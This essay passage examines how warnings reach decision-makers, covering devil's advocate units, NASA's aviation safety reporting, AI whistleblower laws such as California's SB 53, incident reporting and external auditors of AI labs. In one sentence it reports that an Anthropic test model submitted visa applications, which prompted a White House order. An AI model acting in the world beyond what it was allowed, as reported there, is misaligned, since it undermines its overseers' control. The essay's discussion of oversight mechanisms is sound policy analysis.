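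Another problem with such a unit, which more staff wouldn't solve, is that it objects to everything, so an objection alone isn't evidence of a mistake. Its readers have to judge each argument on its merits, which busy officials may not do. If an ordinary analyst objects to 50% of mistaken assessments and 5% of sound ones, an objection from that analyst multiplies the odds of a mistake by ten. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in laboratory groups in 2001 that a person who sincerely disagreed prompted more original thinking than one who played devil's advocate. The Cipher Brief recommends training all analysts to question assumptions instead of relying on lone contrarians.

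More dissent might not have been enough either, since officers had also dismissed the border soldiers' reports. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that civilian leaders' worldviews and priorities explain whether they challenge, discount or ignore warnings. If so, requiring leaders to answer dissenting notes in writing might have helped more than enlarging the unit. Still, one failure doesn't prove that the unit is worthless.

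### Reports that bypass the boss

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 to spread safety warnings. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which removes the names. Pilots had good reason to prefer reporting to NASA over the regulator, because NASA couldn't suspend their licences. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional breach if the person reports it within ten days, though accidents and crimes don't qualify.

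This addresses the fear of punishment, and a junior co-pilot's report reaches the same analysts as a captain's. Flying has become much safer since 1976, but aircraft, training and cockpit warning systems also improved, so it is hard to tell how much the reports contributed. The system also works over weeks and months, so an engineer in Roger Boisjoly's position, with a launch the next morning, would need somebody who could stop the launch that night.

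### Protection for AI staff

The closest US equivalent for AI researchers is a California law, SB 53, signed in September 2025. It bars AI developers from using contracts or policies to stop employees disclosing a catastrophic risk, according to Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*. An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, so a sincere false alarm can still qualify for protection. Violations can cost up to $1 million each, and covered employees can sue over retaliation, according to Greenberg Traurig's article of the same title (2025).

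The law also requires companies to give a quarterly summary of disclosures to their directors and officers, except anyone implicated. In the boiler example, the inspector's warning would bypass the four managers who each halved it, though whoever wrote the summary could soften it too.

Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, welcomes the secure internal channel but criticises the law's protections. One gap is that the law covers staff reports to superiors, the state attorney general or federal authorities, but not to the press or the public. It would not have covered Coxon's post on X.

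Congress has passed no similar law. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, point out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, but many of the dangers that AI staff fear are not yet illegal. The European Union's whistleblower directive has a similar limit. It covers only breaches of EU law, which from August 2026 include breaches of the AI Act. Unlike California's law, it sometimes protects people who go public, for instance when the danger is imminent.

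None of these laws would have helped Harry Markopolos much, because he was already free to speak.

### Incident reports and outside auditors

Required incident reports depend less on anyone's reputation, because they describe something that has already happened. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's emergency services office. The EU's AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

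Washington has relied on pressure. In October 2026 a White House task force told AI companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour at once. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) traces the order to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting but plans a system to give the government early warning of breaches and hacks. Emil Michael, the official in charge of building it, had dismissed Coxon's warning as a "doom loop" a month earlier. He may find a list of actual break-ins harder to dismiss. But if companies report every trivial fault to be safe, his staff could receive too many alerts to take each one seriously, like the nurses who heard 24 alarms an hour.

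Outside auditors could provide the independent second opinion. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and audits (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

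AI companies will hire the people who check them, and an auditor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to report that all is well. Pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, had the same reason, because the factories they inspected chose and paid them. They routinely reported pollution levels just below the legal limit. In a field experiment described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and re-checked their readings. Those auditors wrongly passed far fewer factories, and the factories then polluted less.
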